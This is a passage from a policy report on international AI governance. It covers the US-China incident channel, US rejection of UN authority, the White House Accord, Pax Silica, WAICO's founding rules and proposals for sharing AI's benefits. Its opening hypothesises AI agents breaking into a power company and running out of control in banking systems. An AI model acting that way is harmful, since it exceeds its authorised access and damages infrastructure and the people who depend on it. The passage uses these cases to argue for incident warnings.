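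The incident channel could still be useful if the two governments settle its details. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in the same article, asked whether the text defines an incident and who will answer at each end. If an American company's AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese power company, an official in Beijing would need to reach someone in Washington who knew what the company was doing and could have it stopped, probably within hours. Bessent also expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. They could begin with a few test methods for biological risks that both already use.

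In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to prepare to slow automated AI research through international coordination. IFP, a Washington research institute, recommends using the dialogue with China to write joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI's abilities and to prepare ways to verify compliance. These preparations are modest, but both governments could use them if a serious accident changed their minds.

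Only the United States and China take part in these talks. If an AI agent were operating out of control in the world's banking systems, the two governments might warn each other, while Barbados might learn of it only from its banks' customers. The two governments could agree to send such warnings to every UN member as well. This would take very little effort and would not require them to trust each other more than they do now.

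## When major powers refuse the UN route or found their own organization

The planned incident channel between Washington and Beijing is one of several AI arrangements that the two governments have made outside the UN. The United States rejects UN authority over AI and works with its own companies and a group of partner countries instead. China praises the UN and has also founded WAICO, whose other members have little advanced AI of their own. A UN institution could probably coexist with WAICO. American refusal would hurt the institution much more, because most of the companies and chips it would need to examine are American.

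### Why the United States refuses

In March 2024 the United States drafted the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, and more than 120 states co-sponsored it. US policy changed after Donald Trump returned to office. His administration complained in its July 2025 AI Action Plan that many efforts at the UN, the OECD, the G7 and the ITU had promoted burdensome rules or vague codes of conduct, or had been influenced by Chinese companies with surveillance products. That September Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI".

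The United States strongly objected when the General Assembly approved the Scientific Panel's members in February 2026, according to LexisNexis' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). Its delegate said that AI governance was not for the UN to dictate, and that Washington would not cede authority to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. She also said the selection of the experts was opaque. A week later, at the New Delhi summit, Kratsios again rejected global governance of AI, although the United States endorsed the summit's declaration.

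None of the UN's current AI bodies has any power over a company, so the complaint about control makes more sense as a warning about what they might become. The fear of authoritarian influence is better supported, given what Chinese companies proposed at the ITU, but staying away is an odd remedy because those companies have an easier time at drafting meetings that American delegates miss. The administration may see this. When Trump decided in January 2026 to leave 66 international organizations, including the climate panel that inspired the Scientific Panel, the ITU was not among them.

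The United States also has a reason that its officials don't give. It has three quarters of the known AI supercomputing power, so it has little to gain from a body where it would share decisions with 192 other countries.

The United States opposes UN control over AI but is open to a UN role in at least one narrow task, verifying the ban on biological weapons. The day before Kratsios spoke, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would lead work on an AI system for this purpose, and that he hoped the UN could play a constructive part.

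### The White House Accord and Pax Silica

On 29 September 2026 AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with Trump. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI of any kind. According to Reuters, the White House said in early December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

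The Accord covers most of the leading American developers and had deadlines within about two months, which no UN process has come close to matching. Its main weakness is that each company hires its own auditor. An auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient, as credit-rating agencies were with the banks that paid them before the 2008 financial crisis. Breaking a promise under the Accord is also not illegal, though a company might hesitate to anger a government that stopped Anthropic's foreign sales with one letter in June.

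Foreign governments have no announced role in choosing the auditors or reading their reports. If an auditor found that a model gave dangerous help with pathogens, Barbados would learn of it only if the company or the US government disclosed it. The companies could easily improve on this by giving the Scientific Panel a summary of each audit. The United States could allow this without recognizing any UN authority.

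Abroad, the United States works through Pax Silica, a group of countries that cooperate on the AI supply chain. It began in December 2025 with Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. On 15 November 2026 the State Department announced that nine partners, including India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, had joined the United States in the San Francisco Declaration (VOA, *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, 2026). The signatories will work together to prevent theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology and to protect the ports, power supplies and networks that the industry needs.

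Most of this protects the supply of AI, and very little concerns whether a model is safe to release. The Accord covers safety inside American companies, and the talks with China cover serious incidents. A country outside Pax Silica has no seat in any of the three.

### A UN institution without the United States

If every country except the United States admitted UN inspectors, then by the 2025 figures they could examine the developers of 48 of that year's 107 notable models, but only a quarter of the computing power in the largest known AI supercomputers. They might also reach some American-owned data centers abroad, since a host country can make inspection a condition of operating there. But the companies could then move their most sensitive work back to the United States.

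The law of the sea shows roughly how long such an arrangement can last. The UN convention took effect in 1994 and created the International Seabed Authority to control seabed mining beyond national waters. The United States never ratified the convention but caused the Authority little trouble while nobody was ready to mine. In April 2025, President Trump ordered his officials to speed up American permits for mining there, without waiting for the Authority to finish its rules. A rule can last for decades without a great power's participation if that power has no pressing wish to break it, but in AI the United States already has that wish.

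A UN body could do some useful work without American consent. It could test any model after its release, using downloaded weights for many Chinese models and ordinary paid accounts for American ones. It could collect incident reports from the countries where the harm occurred and publish comparisons for procurement offices. It could also draft contract terms for small governments that buy AI, including the right, which Mia Mottley wanted, to cut off a model in an emergency.

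Without American cooperation, a UN body could not test the strongest models before release, check what happens inside the laboratories or stop a training run, and these are the functions that matter most for catastrophic risk. The European Union can demand information from American developers that sell there and could share some of it with the UN body, but confidentiality rules would limit how much.

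Funding would also be a problem, because the United States owes the largest share of the UN's regular budget, 22 percent, and has recently paid late or not in full. But the country could come back, since its policy on AI at the UN reversed within two years and a serious accident might reverse it again. The institution should therefore publish its test methods in a form that American companies and their auditors could use now.

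### What WAICO's founders agreed to

*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organization that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. As an independent organization, it needs no General Assembly mandate, reports to no UN body and takes no money from the UN budget.

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean in Greece, goes through WAICO's founding agreement article by article. Article 2 gives four purposes: to make human-centered AI available to all, to expand cooperation in an open and non-discriminatory environment, to narrow the gap in access to AI, and to deal jointly with its risks. Article 3 lists more practical tasks: matching members that need AI technology with members that can supply it, helping build skills, aligning national strategies, rules and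 technical standards, encouraging open-source development, and supporting governance of AI within the UN. Both articles concern civilian AI.

WAICO's functions do not include testing or inspection. It could still help its members agree on a safety standard, but as designed it is much closer to a development and trade organization than to the IAEA.

The table combines Magliveras's account with two others. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* comes from SESEC, a project that represents European standards bodies in China. Sytnik (2026), a member of the BRICS–Russia Expert Council, wrote *Интеллектуальное большинство* for the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

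| Subject | Rule | Likely effect on a small member |
|---|---|---|
| Joining | Any state can apply, and the Council decides | No political test, though current members choose |
| Observers | The Council can admit non-member states and intergovernmental organizations | A cautious government can watch first |
| Council | All members have one vote each; decisions need consensus or, failing that, two thirds of those voting | Formal equality with China |
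| Secretariat | Based in Shanghai, with regard for regional balance | Countries with staff in Shanghai will probably shape most drafts |
| Money | Annual contributions, approved gifts and income from projects | Modest dues, but a large donor could pay for most activities |
| Disputes | Consultation, with no compulsory arbitration | Nowhere to appeal |
| Leaving | At least one year's notice | Easy, once it has paid what it owes |

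Two thirds of the members make a quorum. With 38 members, the quorum is 26, so 18 votes could pass a decision at a poorly attended session, and fewer if some members abstained. Magliveras puts the minimum for 29 members at 13 votes, but the rule as he describes it gives 14. He also worries about the start, because the agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. Two members would then be a quorum, and if one abstained, the other could decide alone.

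WAICO's contributions follow the classes of the Universal Postal Union, where the top class has long paid 50 units and the poorest members half a unit, a ratio of 100 to one. On the UN scale, China pays about 20,000 times as much as the smallest contributors. If China paid 50 units to WAICO and the other 37 members averaged three, China would provide a large but not controlling share of the regular budget, 31 percent.

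Gifts are the bigger risk. Governments, companies and individuals can give money if the Council approves and the gift does not distort WAICO's purposes. Sytnik points out that the agreement does not limit one donor's share or require a public register of gifts, a procedure for conflicts of interest or a standing body of independent experts. These criticisms carry some weight because Sytnik is connected with BRICS, the group of emerging economies that includes China and Russia. Lawfare recommends that an international AI organization be able to do its core work even if all voluntary contributions stopped, and the members could still write that into WAICO's financial rules.

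China's legislature approved ratification on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). The Russian government accepted the agreement later that month, Vesti (2026) reported. A third state has to do the same. Klerk.ru (2026), a Russian business site, gives 26 November as the date the agreement takes effect, but it gives the same date for Russia's decree and may have confused the two.

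The members have begun to meet anyway. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* describes a November meeting in Beijing as the organization's first summit. Iran asked there for affordable access to chips and models and for a department of AI ethics. An Iranian diplomat also accused the United States and Israel of using AI in their war against Iran. Military AI is outside WAICO's mandate, but the accusation was easier to make in a forum without Western members.

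### Who joined

Twenty-nine countries signed on 16 July 2026. Eight more signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. Sytnik reports that China's foreign minister had counted 38 founders by 12 August, and Yicai (2026) reports that his ministry gave the same number on 9 November. SESEC names 37, with 16 in its Asian group (which includes Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe.

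The World Bank classifies Brunei, Oman and Russia as high-income and the great majority of the 37 members as middle-income, including Brazil, China, Indonesia and South Africa. Only a few of the world's poorest countries belong, such as Mozambique, Sudan and Togo. SESEC repeats a Chinese estimate that nearly half of the world's population lives in the member countries. The populations of the 37 add up to about 40 percent of the world total, and more than two fifths of those people live in China.

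The Economist Intelligence Unit's democracy index for 2024 classifies 24 of the 37 as authoritarian, five as hybrid regimes and six as flawed democracies (Brazil, Indonesia, Lesotho, Malaysia, Serbia and South Africa). It does not rate Brunei, an absolute monarchy, or Dominica, which holds competitive elections. If all 37 voted, the authoritarian members and Brunei would have exactly the 25 votes needed for a two-thirds majority. They would seldom all vote the same way. Vietnam, for example, has a long territorial dispute with China. But the democratic members could not block a decision on their own if the others agreed.

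India is the most important developing country missing from SESEC's list. It belongs to BRICS, but chose Pax Silica over WAICO. Also missing are Mexico, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, whose prime minister spoke at the launch. Bangladesh chose to be an observer, and Singapore was still considering its invitation in August. No member of the G7 or the European Union has joined. China invited the EU in October, according to Zerkalo.az (2026), an Azerbaijani news site that cited the Brussels outlet Rapporteur. By then the EU had signed up to Pax Silica.

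### A voice, a standards channel or a supplier

China presents WAICO as an answer to the demands of developing countries, and António Guterres gave that view some support at the launch. He called the organization a "natural development" of China's 2023 initiative on AI governance and said every nation needs a seat at the table, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Equal votes are a real concession from a country far larger than its partners, and Kenya or Laos had no comparable position in the G7's work. But the votes cover only WAICO's own activities, and WAICO has no authority over Chinese laboratories, so Laos could not use its vote to delay the release of a Chinese model.

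Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19 argues in CEIAS that China could use WAICO to make its own approach normal. Institutions train officials, set technical standards and build lasting networks, he argues, and the habits formed there gradually become accepted as best practice. WAICO's members could carry China's ideas into the ITU and the UN, so it would not have to replace them. The Business Times' *Waico* likewise argues that the organization could shape how the world uses AI without formal authority. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of former Soviet states, lists harmonizing technical standards first among WAICO's main functions.

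This could well happen, though there is little sign of it yet. China won wide support at the UN for its 2024 resolution without a new organization. WAICO's 38 members are far short of a majority in the General Assembly.

Veronika Blablová, also in CEIAS, sees WAICO mostly as a way to group technology projects that China already runs with individual countries, and thinks it a mistake to treat it mainly as a maker of norms. The offers at its launch fit that description: a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries, cooperation centers with regional groups, and training places. She expects Chinese norms to spread more through models and equipment than through documents. A ministry that builds its services on Qwen would probably use the testing tools that come with it, even if its delegate had not voted for a Chinese standard.

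Blablová's reading fits the evidence best so far. It also implies that WAICO would have much less to offer if Chinese companies stopped giving away their models' weights, which may happen. Chatham House cites a Financial Times report that Chinese agencies have discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should still be able to download the weights. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, doubts that the companies can make money from models they give away.

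The Soviet Union tried something similar with satellites in 1971, when it and eight allies founded Intersputnik. Intersputnik gave every member one vote, while Intelsat still weighted votes by use. Intersputnik stayed far smaller because Intelsat connected its members to many more of the countries they wanted to call. The Soviet Union joined Intelsat in 1991. China starts from a stronger position because people in many countries already choose to use its AI models.

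WAICO doesn't directly take anything away from the UN. It promises to support the Global Digital Compact, and its Council could admit UN agencies as observers. But it would weaken the UN indirectly if ministers began to rely on WAICO in Shanghai to get things done and treated the UN in New York as a place for speeches.

### Playing forums against each other

Kazakhstan shows what a well-placed state can get from the competition, though most of the benefits are still only promised. Its minister for AI, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the accession to Pax Silica in Washington on 25 June 2026 and the WAICO agreement in Shanghai three weeks later. He hoped for investment, computing resources and access to trusted models from the United States, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative to Develop AI Infrastructure* (2026). In Shanghai, Kazakhstan's president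 offered to host WAICO's office for Central Asia, Caixin Global reported. Madiyev also joined a commission on AI under the ITU, and Astana Hub reports that a Kazakh center joined a global network for building AI skills.

Very few small states have Kazakhstan's combination of critical minerals, energy, a useful location and a deputy prime minister who works on AI. Kenya has done something similar with less attention. It signed the WAICO agreement and also belongs to the network of AI safety institutes that Britain coordinates. If Kenyan testers learn a method from Britain and use it on a Chinese model in a WAICO project, both WAICO and the network gain something they would otherwise lack.

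Weaker states have also won changes to rules by moving between forums. Laurence Helfer described the best-known case in "Regime Shifting" (2004). The World Trade Organization's patent agreement threatened to make medicines more expensive, so developing countries raised the issue in health, biodiversity and human rights bodies, where they had more allies. In 2001 trade ministers declared in Doha that the agreement should not prevent governments from protecting public health. But the developing countries had help from well-organized campaigners, and they included Brazil and India, which had large drug industries. The United States then shifted forums too, and wrote stricter patent rules into trade agreements with individual countries.

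Eyal Benvenisti and George Downs argue in "The Empire's New Clothes" (2007) that multiplying forums generally suits powerful states. Narrow, separate agreements make it harder for weak states to trade support on one subject for support on another, and a powerful state that dislikes the result in one forum can start again in another. AI governance now looks rather like this. A small country cannot trade its vote on terminology at the Global Dialogue for better terms on chips, because the countries that control the chips discuss them in Pax Silica.

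States also need staff to follow each forum. If following one properly took eight weeks of an official's year, including reading drafts, consulting other ministries and attending meetings, an official with 46 working weeks could cover five. The Global Dialogue, the ITU, UNESCO's work on AI ethics, the ISO/IEC committee and the AI summits already make five, so that official could not also cover WAICO. Dominica, with about 70,000 people, might struggle to spare even one official for this work.

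Signing a treaty is much easier than taking part in the organization it creates. Of the eight countries that joined WAICO at the end of July, only Brunei and Togo sent ministers, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The other six, including Dominica, sent diplomats already based in Beijing. Signing through diplomats is normal for treaties and proves nothing about those governments' plans, but the membership list doesn't show which members will read the organization's drafts.

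The great powers may also end this bargaining. Sytnik reports that Washington has written a warning, so far only in draft, that countries joining a rival Chinese system could lose their place in Pax Silica. Kazakhstan did not sign the San Francisco Declaration in November, but neither did Finland, Norway or the Philippines, so its absence may mean nothing. If Washington enforced such a rule, a state would have to choose a side and could no longer bargain once it had chosen.

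Competition between forums appears to help some developing countries obtain technology, especially those with minerals, a large market or a good location. But it probably does small states more harm than good when safety rules are written, because the leading developers make their commitments in forums where small states have no vote, and small states have too few people to follow both those forums and the ones where they do vote. This judgment rests mostly on older cases and on how few poor countries attend standards meetings, since WAICO and Pax Silica are each no more than a year old.

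A small government could therefore accept training and models from anyone and save its few specialists for one rule-making forum. The UN could help by having the Global Dialogue's staff track what WAICO, Pax Silica and the summits are drafting, and send every member a short comparison with the deadlines for comment.

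## How money, compute and access to AI could be shared

Benefit sharing gives states without advanced AI industries money, compute, model access or training. It is partly aid, but it is also one of the few things that leading states could trade for other countries' agreement to limits on AI. The largest UN proposal would provide far too little money to build advanced AI, though it could pay for the people and equipment to use it. A country that accepted limits would probably want dependable access to models that others control, which is much harder to promise credibly than money. A small government that accepts training and models from any provider still has to judge what each offer is worth.

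### What there is to share

Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, divide the options into AI's inputs, finished systems and profits. The arrangements might look like this:

| Resource | Who would pay | Who would decide | Who would receive it | Likely conditions |
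|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Governments and foundations | A fund's board, or each donor | Governments, or people directly as cash | Spending reports and agreed targets |
| Compute | Governments, foundations and cloud companies | Whoever runs the shared pool | Universities, ministries and local firms | Monitoring of large jobs, and no high-risk training |
| Model access | AI companies, or governments that subsidize them | The company, within its government's export rules | Anyone with a connection | Usage rules and sometimes identity checks |
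| Training | Governments, companies and universities | Usually whoever runs the course | Officials, students and engineers | Sometimes a promise to return home |
| A share of profits | AI companies and their shareholders | A trust, a public fund or the company | Governments or individuals | No payment until profits pass a set level |

Donors might want to speed up growth in poorer countries, help them build and regulate their own technology, or serve their own interests. Self-interest probably explains much of the actual spending. For example, the US Export-Import Bank, which helps foreign customers buy American products, authorized nearly $8 million for AI purchases by low- and middle-income countries between January 2020 and September 2023. A donor that gains customers or allies this way has a reason to keep giving, but also to choose aid that suits its own companies.

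These resources are much more useful together than separately, because a country needs engineers to make use of chips, and they tend to leave if they have none to work with. Dennis and colleagues cite a figure that only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India were still there in 2022. If a training program doesn't lead to local jobs, its graduates may mostly leave to work in places like California.

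Cheaper access is easier to arrange. In January 2025, a $20 monthly ChatGPT subscription cost at least a fifth of the average monthly income in a low-income country. Companies could charge less in poor countries, as Netflix and Microsoft already did, although customers elsewhere might disguise their location to get the lower price. OpenAI has since introduced a cheaper plan, starting in India in August 2025. Some benefit sharing is therefore redundant, because companies will do it anyway to win customers. Aid should go first to what companies neglect, such as rural internet connections and data in languages with few speakers.

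The largest sums could come from profits. Under the Windfall Clause, a 2019 proposal, AI companies would promise to give away part of any future profits above a very high threshold, such as a noticeable fraction of world output. One percent of world output is more than $1 trillion, while the five specialist developers whose sales the UN's Scientific Panel counted had $73 billion in annualized revenue, before any costs. Companies would owe nothing for now under a clause with that threshold, which is partly why they might agree to it.

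Companies can also drop such promises when they become expensive. OpenAI originally capped its investors' returns and planned to send anything above the cap to its nonprofit parent. It removed the cap when it restructured in 2025, leaving the nonprofit with about a quarter of the shares. A binding contract with an outside trust would be safer than a rule the company can rewrite.

### The proposed Global Fund for AI

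António Guterres set out the most developed public scheme in the United Nations report *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (July 2025). It divides countries into five tiers. Tier 0 countries have unreliable electricity and connections, few trained people and usually no national AI strategy. Tier 4 countries train their own large models. In 2024, 59 percent of UN members had no AI strategy, including 84 percent of the least developed countries.

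The Global Fund for AI would start with $1 billion to $3 billion and spend two to four years moving a group of countries from tier 0 to tier 1. A tier 1 country has basic computing in its universities or ministries and is trying out AI in areas such as health and farming. Private investors rarely finance this first step because the returns are too low.

A steering committee of donors, recipients, UN agencies and other groups would guide the fund. Independent experts would assess proposals, and the fund would publish contributions and decisions. The plan does not specify how many seats recipients would have or how the committee would vote. Requiring separate majorities of donors and recipients, as the ozone fund does, would be sensible.

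Guterres's main model for an AI fund is the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which has paid out more than $65 billion since 2002. National groups design the programs, and later payments depend on meeting agreed targets. This works well when results are easy to count, like mosquito nets or patients on treatment. An AI fund could count training certificates, but a ministry could issue hundreds without gaining anyone able to test an AI model.

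The money would come mainly from governments and foundations, but the report also suggests several newer methods. For example, technology platforms could voluntarily give 0.01 to 0.05 percent of the value of their transactions. At the higher rate, raising $3 billion would take $6 trillion of transactions, roughly a year of the world's online retail sales. The report's precedent is a charge on airline tickets, which took almost two decades from 2006 to raise over $2.5 billion for global health. But in France, which led the scheme, the charge is a compulsory tax on passengers.

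Donors could also sign binding pledges lasting 10 to 20 years, and the fund would sell bonds backed by those pledges to get the money at once. Gavi, the vaccine alliance, nearly doubled its funding this way in the first five years. Bonds would suit power lines, undersea cables and perhaps universities. They would be a poor way to buy chips, because donors would still be paying long after the chips were obsolete.

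Creditors could cancel debt if the borrower spent an equivalent amount on AI. This would help a government that is making its payments, since it could redirect the money. A government that has already stopped paying would gain no cash and would have a new spending obligation.

### What $3 billion would buy

In New Delhi in February 2026, Guterres urged $3 billion in investment, the top of his range. He called this less than 1 percent of one technology company's annual revenue, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General, at AI Impact Summit, Urges $3 Billion in Investment*. That is true only of the few companies with annual revenue above $300 billion.

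Spending on computing is a better comparison. xAI's Colossus had $7 billion of hardware, including roughly 200,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or $35,000 per chip with servers and networking. At that price, $3 billion would buy about 86,000 chips. Google has almost 60 times that much computing power. The five large US companies are projected to make $770 billion of capital investments in 2026, an average of $154 billion each. At that rate, an average company would spend $3 billion in about a week.

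Newer chips provide more computing power per dollar, but the companies can buy those too. The fund would also have to pay for electricity. If each chip used as much power as those in Colossus, 86,000 chips would draw about 130 megawatts, most of what Barbados uses at its peak.

The fund would have to spend much of its money on people, data and connections. A quarter of the fund, $750 million, would buy about 230 chips for each of the 92 UN members that are least developed, landlocked developing or small island states. Those 230 chips would take around four months to perform 10²⁴ calculations, the threshold at which one version of the certification plan would require a license. A country could not train a frontier model with them, but it could adapt a smaller model to a local language and run it for a health service.

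If the Caribbean Community's fourteen UN members pooled their shares, they would have about 3,300 chips. Pooling makes sense because one small country would leave its chips idle much of the time and might struggle to employ the engineers to maintain them. The members would have to agree on where to put the machines and whose work goes first. A hurricane forecast should come before a student project, but the members would need a rule for choosing between two ministries with urgent deadlines.

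The other $2.25 billion would give each of the 92 countries about $24 million, or $6 million a year for four years. That is more than the $4 million assumed earlier for a regulator with 30 specialists. The fund, though small compared with Google's budget, could therefore pay for a poor country's first team able to check the AI it buys.

### Targets, plans and deliveries

Announcements about AI aid often mix up targets, pledges and payments. The $3 billion is only a target. After publishing his financing report, Guterres promised consultations with governments and possible funders, according to the United Nations. In July 2026 he said in Shanghai that he would soon present recommendations for the fund, according to the Anadolu news agency (Berker, 2026). On 23 November, with his term due to end in December, he was still describing the fund as something he had proposed (WAM, 2026). Neither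 news report names a donor.

| Scheme | Announcement | Progress reported by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Global Fund for AI | A $3 billion target | Still a proposal |
| UN-supported capacity-building network | Centers that share training, expertise and resources | Launched in July, now with 27 centers in five regions |
| Regional GPU pools | An idea from the Bridgetown summit, without a sum | Still a proposal |
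| Chinese training offer | About 5,000 places | Planned, with no reported total of people trained |
| African AI fund | $60 billion | Governments resolved in 2025 to create it |

The network is the only item in the table that clearly exists. Saudi Arabia and Kenya gathered support for it, according to Al Riyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia, Kenya Call for Inclusive AI Capacity-Building at High-Level UNGA Event*. HIIG (2026), the network's first German member, reports that it opened in Geneva on 5 July with members from more than 20 countries, mainly universities, research centers and civil society groups. Because these institutions already had staff and buildings, the network could start quickly. The number of people the centers have trained would be a more useful figure to publish than the number of centers.

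Participants at the Bridgetown summit wanted every country to have a basic level of computing power. According to Xinhua, they suggested that governments, businesses and charities create shared regional pools of GPUs, the chips that run most AI. A pool could start small, using computing time donated by a cloud company. This would avoid the cost of a building, but the company could end the arrangement.

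China plans to offer its training places through cooperation centers linked to ASEAN, the African Union, BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security and economic group in Asia, according to Chatham House. The four groups have nearly 80 member countries besides China, so an equal division would give each country about 65 places. That number could help the government of Laos substantially but make almost no difference to India's. The value of a place also depends on the course, since a week of product demonstrations would count the same as a year of engineering.

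The African fund's announced size is much larger than that of the UN's fund. But the United Nations warned in 2025 that several AI funds had been announced without a clear source of money. It also found that even a fund covering all 54 African countries could leave 48 vulnerable states elsewhere, including many of the Caribbean and Pacific islands, without assured support.

The New Delhi summit also addressed access to computing, and produced a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI. The summit's declaration takes note of the charter, according to the South Centre, a think tank of developing countries. In diplomatic language, taking note of a text is weaker than endorsing it and does not commit anyone to fund it.

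### Hosted access or the model itself

With hosted access, the model stays on the developer's computers, and a user such as a hospital in Senegal sends it questions and receives answers. The developer can watch for misuse, fix faults and block a dangerous customer. It can also raise the price or withdraw the model, and the hospital may have to send patient data abroad. In January 2025 OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Belarus, China, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Syria or Venezuela, so patients and dissidents there lost access along with their governments.

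If the developer hands over the weights instead, the hospital gains the independence that open-weight models offer, but nobody can recall the copy if it later proves dangerous. Free weights can also be expensive to use. Chatham House reports that Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. If each takes up one byte, just holding the model in memory requires at least 35 H100 chips, which would cost about $1.2 million at Colossus's price. A government could buy that hardware for a national health service, but could hardly buy it for every clinic.

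A developer could share a model without handing it over outright by putting an encrypted copy in a regional data center, where local staff would keep patient data and the developer or an international body would hold the keys. Dennis and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could also classify the jobs on shared computers to check that nobody is training a high-risk model. Such checks would reduce the danger, but they would also let outsiders see what a country is doing, and some governments want their own computing to avoid that.

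For most public services, it is probably better to share an older open model that testers have examined thoroughly, since the recipient can keep it. Hosted access suits the strongest models, where a mistake could do more harm. Keeping those models hosted will offer less protection if open models remain only months behind, because anyone refused access could soon download a similar model.

A shared pool of compute large enough for serious research could also support a dangerous project, and if it brought more developers to the frontier, competition might lead them to cut corners on safety. The UN fund would add little to either risk if it spread its chips across dozens of countries. A rich government that gave a rival tens of thousands of chips would have much more reason to monitor their use.

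### The nuclear bargain

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the usual model for exchanging benefits for restraint. States without nuclear weapons agree to forgo them and accept inspections. In return, Article IV recognizes their right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits states to cooperate in developing it where they can, with particular regard for developing areas. Article VI also requires all parties to negotiate in good faith toward nuclear disarmament.

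Almost every state joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but help with peaceful uses was only one reason. Many had no realistic prospect of building a bomb and mainly wanted their neighbors to give up the option. Others relied on American or Soviet protection. Funding for the help has also been less secure than funding for inspections, because IAEA members must pay toward inspections while the agency's technical aid depends largely on voluntary contributions.

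Peaceful nuclear assistance could also spread dangerous capability. In 1974 India, which had not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In "Spreading Temptation" (2009), the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found that countries receiving civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to start weapons programs, especially if they also faced military threats. Some of these countries may have sought assistance because they already wanted weapons, so the link does not show how much the assistance itself mattered.

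The bargain would be harder to apply to AI because its useful and dangerous abilities are harder to separate. A power reactor can run on uranium too weakly enriched for a bomb, but a model capable enough in virology to help design a vaccine may also help someone design a pathogen. Companies already sell AI almost everywhere, so an offer of ordinary chatbot access would be little incentive. The leading states would have to offer something scarce, such as early access to the best tools for finding software flaws, guaranteed access during a shortage, or a vote on safety rules.

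*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) discusses sharing money, compute or access to AI as a way to attract states behind the frontier to an agreement, and notes that leading states may like it because it wins them customers. States without advanced AI also have other reasons to accept limits. They often have weaker defenses against AI-assisted attacks, and many would give up only projects they could not afford. Middle-income countries with growing AI industries have more to lose from limits.

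Veria, the invented middle-income country with a medical AI company, could spend $1 billion on its own frontier model, with a one in five chance of gaining $8 billion. On average it would come out $600 million ahead. Whether it accepts guaranteed access to foreign models instead depends more on whether it believes the promise than on how generous the offer is. Access worth $150 million a year for ten years would be worth $1.5 billion, and Veria should take it. But if Veria expected the access to end after three years, the offer would be worth only $450 million, and it would do better to build.

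A leading state might gain from keeping that promise, since Veria would have less reason to race. But Dennis and colleagues caution that sharing technology can also encourage a race if it brings the state that is behind close enough to win. Sharing finished services is less likely to do this than sharing the methods for building them.

Paying states for restraint also raises a question of fairness. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) records the argument that everyone bears some of AI's risk and so should share its benefits, but observes that many treaties work more like deals. The Nagoya Protocol, for example, can crudely be seen as payment for access to genetic resources. If AI benefits were simply payment for giving up dangerous projects, Barbados would get nothing because it has none, and another government could start one in order to be paid to stop.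 The United States made a deal of this kind in 1994, when it promised North Korea two power reactors in return for freezing its plutonium program. Neither reactor was finished, and the deal collapsed within a decade.

An AI agreement should give benefits to every state that follows its rules, and more to poorer states. The leading developers would also have to accept tests and limits, to avoid a grievance like the one under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose other members have resented the five nuclear powers' failure to disarm for decades. Compulsory contributions should fund the benefits as well as the inspectors.

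### When donors withdraw, buy votes or help only the few

Donors sometimes break their promises. The United States pledged $3 billion to the UN-backed Green Climate Fund in 2014 and had paid $1 billion when a new administration stopped payments in 2017. Only five of 31 wealthy donor countries exceeded the UN's aid target of 0.7 percent of national income in 2023. With AI, the damage could be sudden, as France learned when it lost access to Anthropic's strongest models in June 2026. A country that had rebuilt its tax office around a donated model could be worse off if the model were withdrawn than if it had never accepted it.

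Recipients can reduce the risk of losing funding or access by asking for money in advance, owning the machines, keeping an open model as a backup and using more than one supplier. A contract could require a year's notice before access ends, except in an emergency. A government could still order its companies to cut off a country, but a hospital there could carry on with the weaker backup model.

Aid can also buy diplomatic support. In "How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?" (2006), Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found that US aid to a developing country rose by an average of 59 percent while it held a temporary seat on the Council, and UN aid rose by 8 percent. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (2025), Wiaterek and Snoeij argue that rivalry between the United States and China already influences how AI's benefits spread. A leading state could restrict technology that companies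 would otherwise have sold, then offer to relax the restriction as a favor.

A common fund would weaken the link between aid and votes if it allocated money by a published formula based on income, population and internet access. The 8 percent figure suggests that a Security Council seat affects UN aid less than American aid, but does still affect it. Some conditions on aid are still reasonable, such as asking a country to report serious AI accidents in return for help with reporting them. This is quite different from asking it to overlook a donor's unsafe model.

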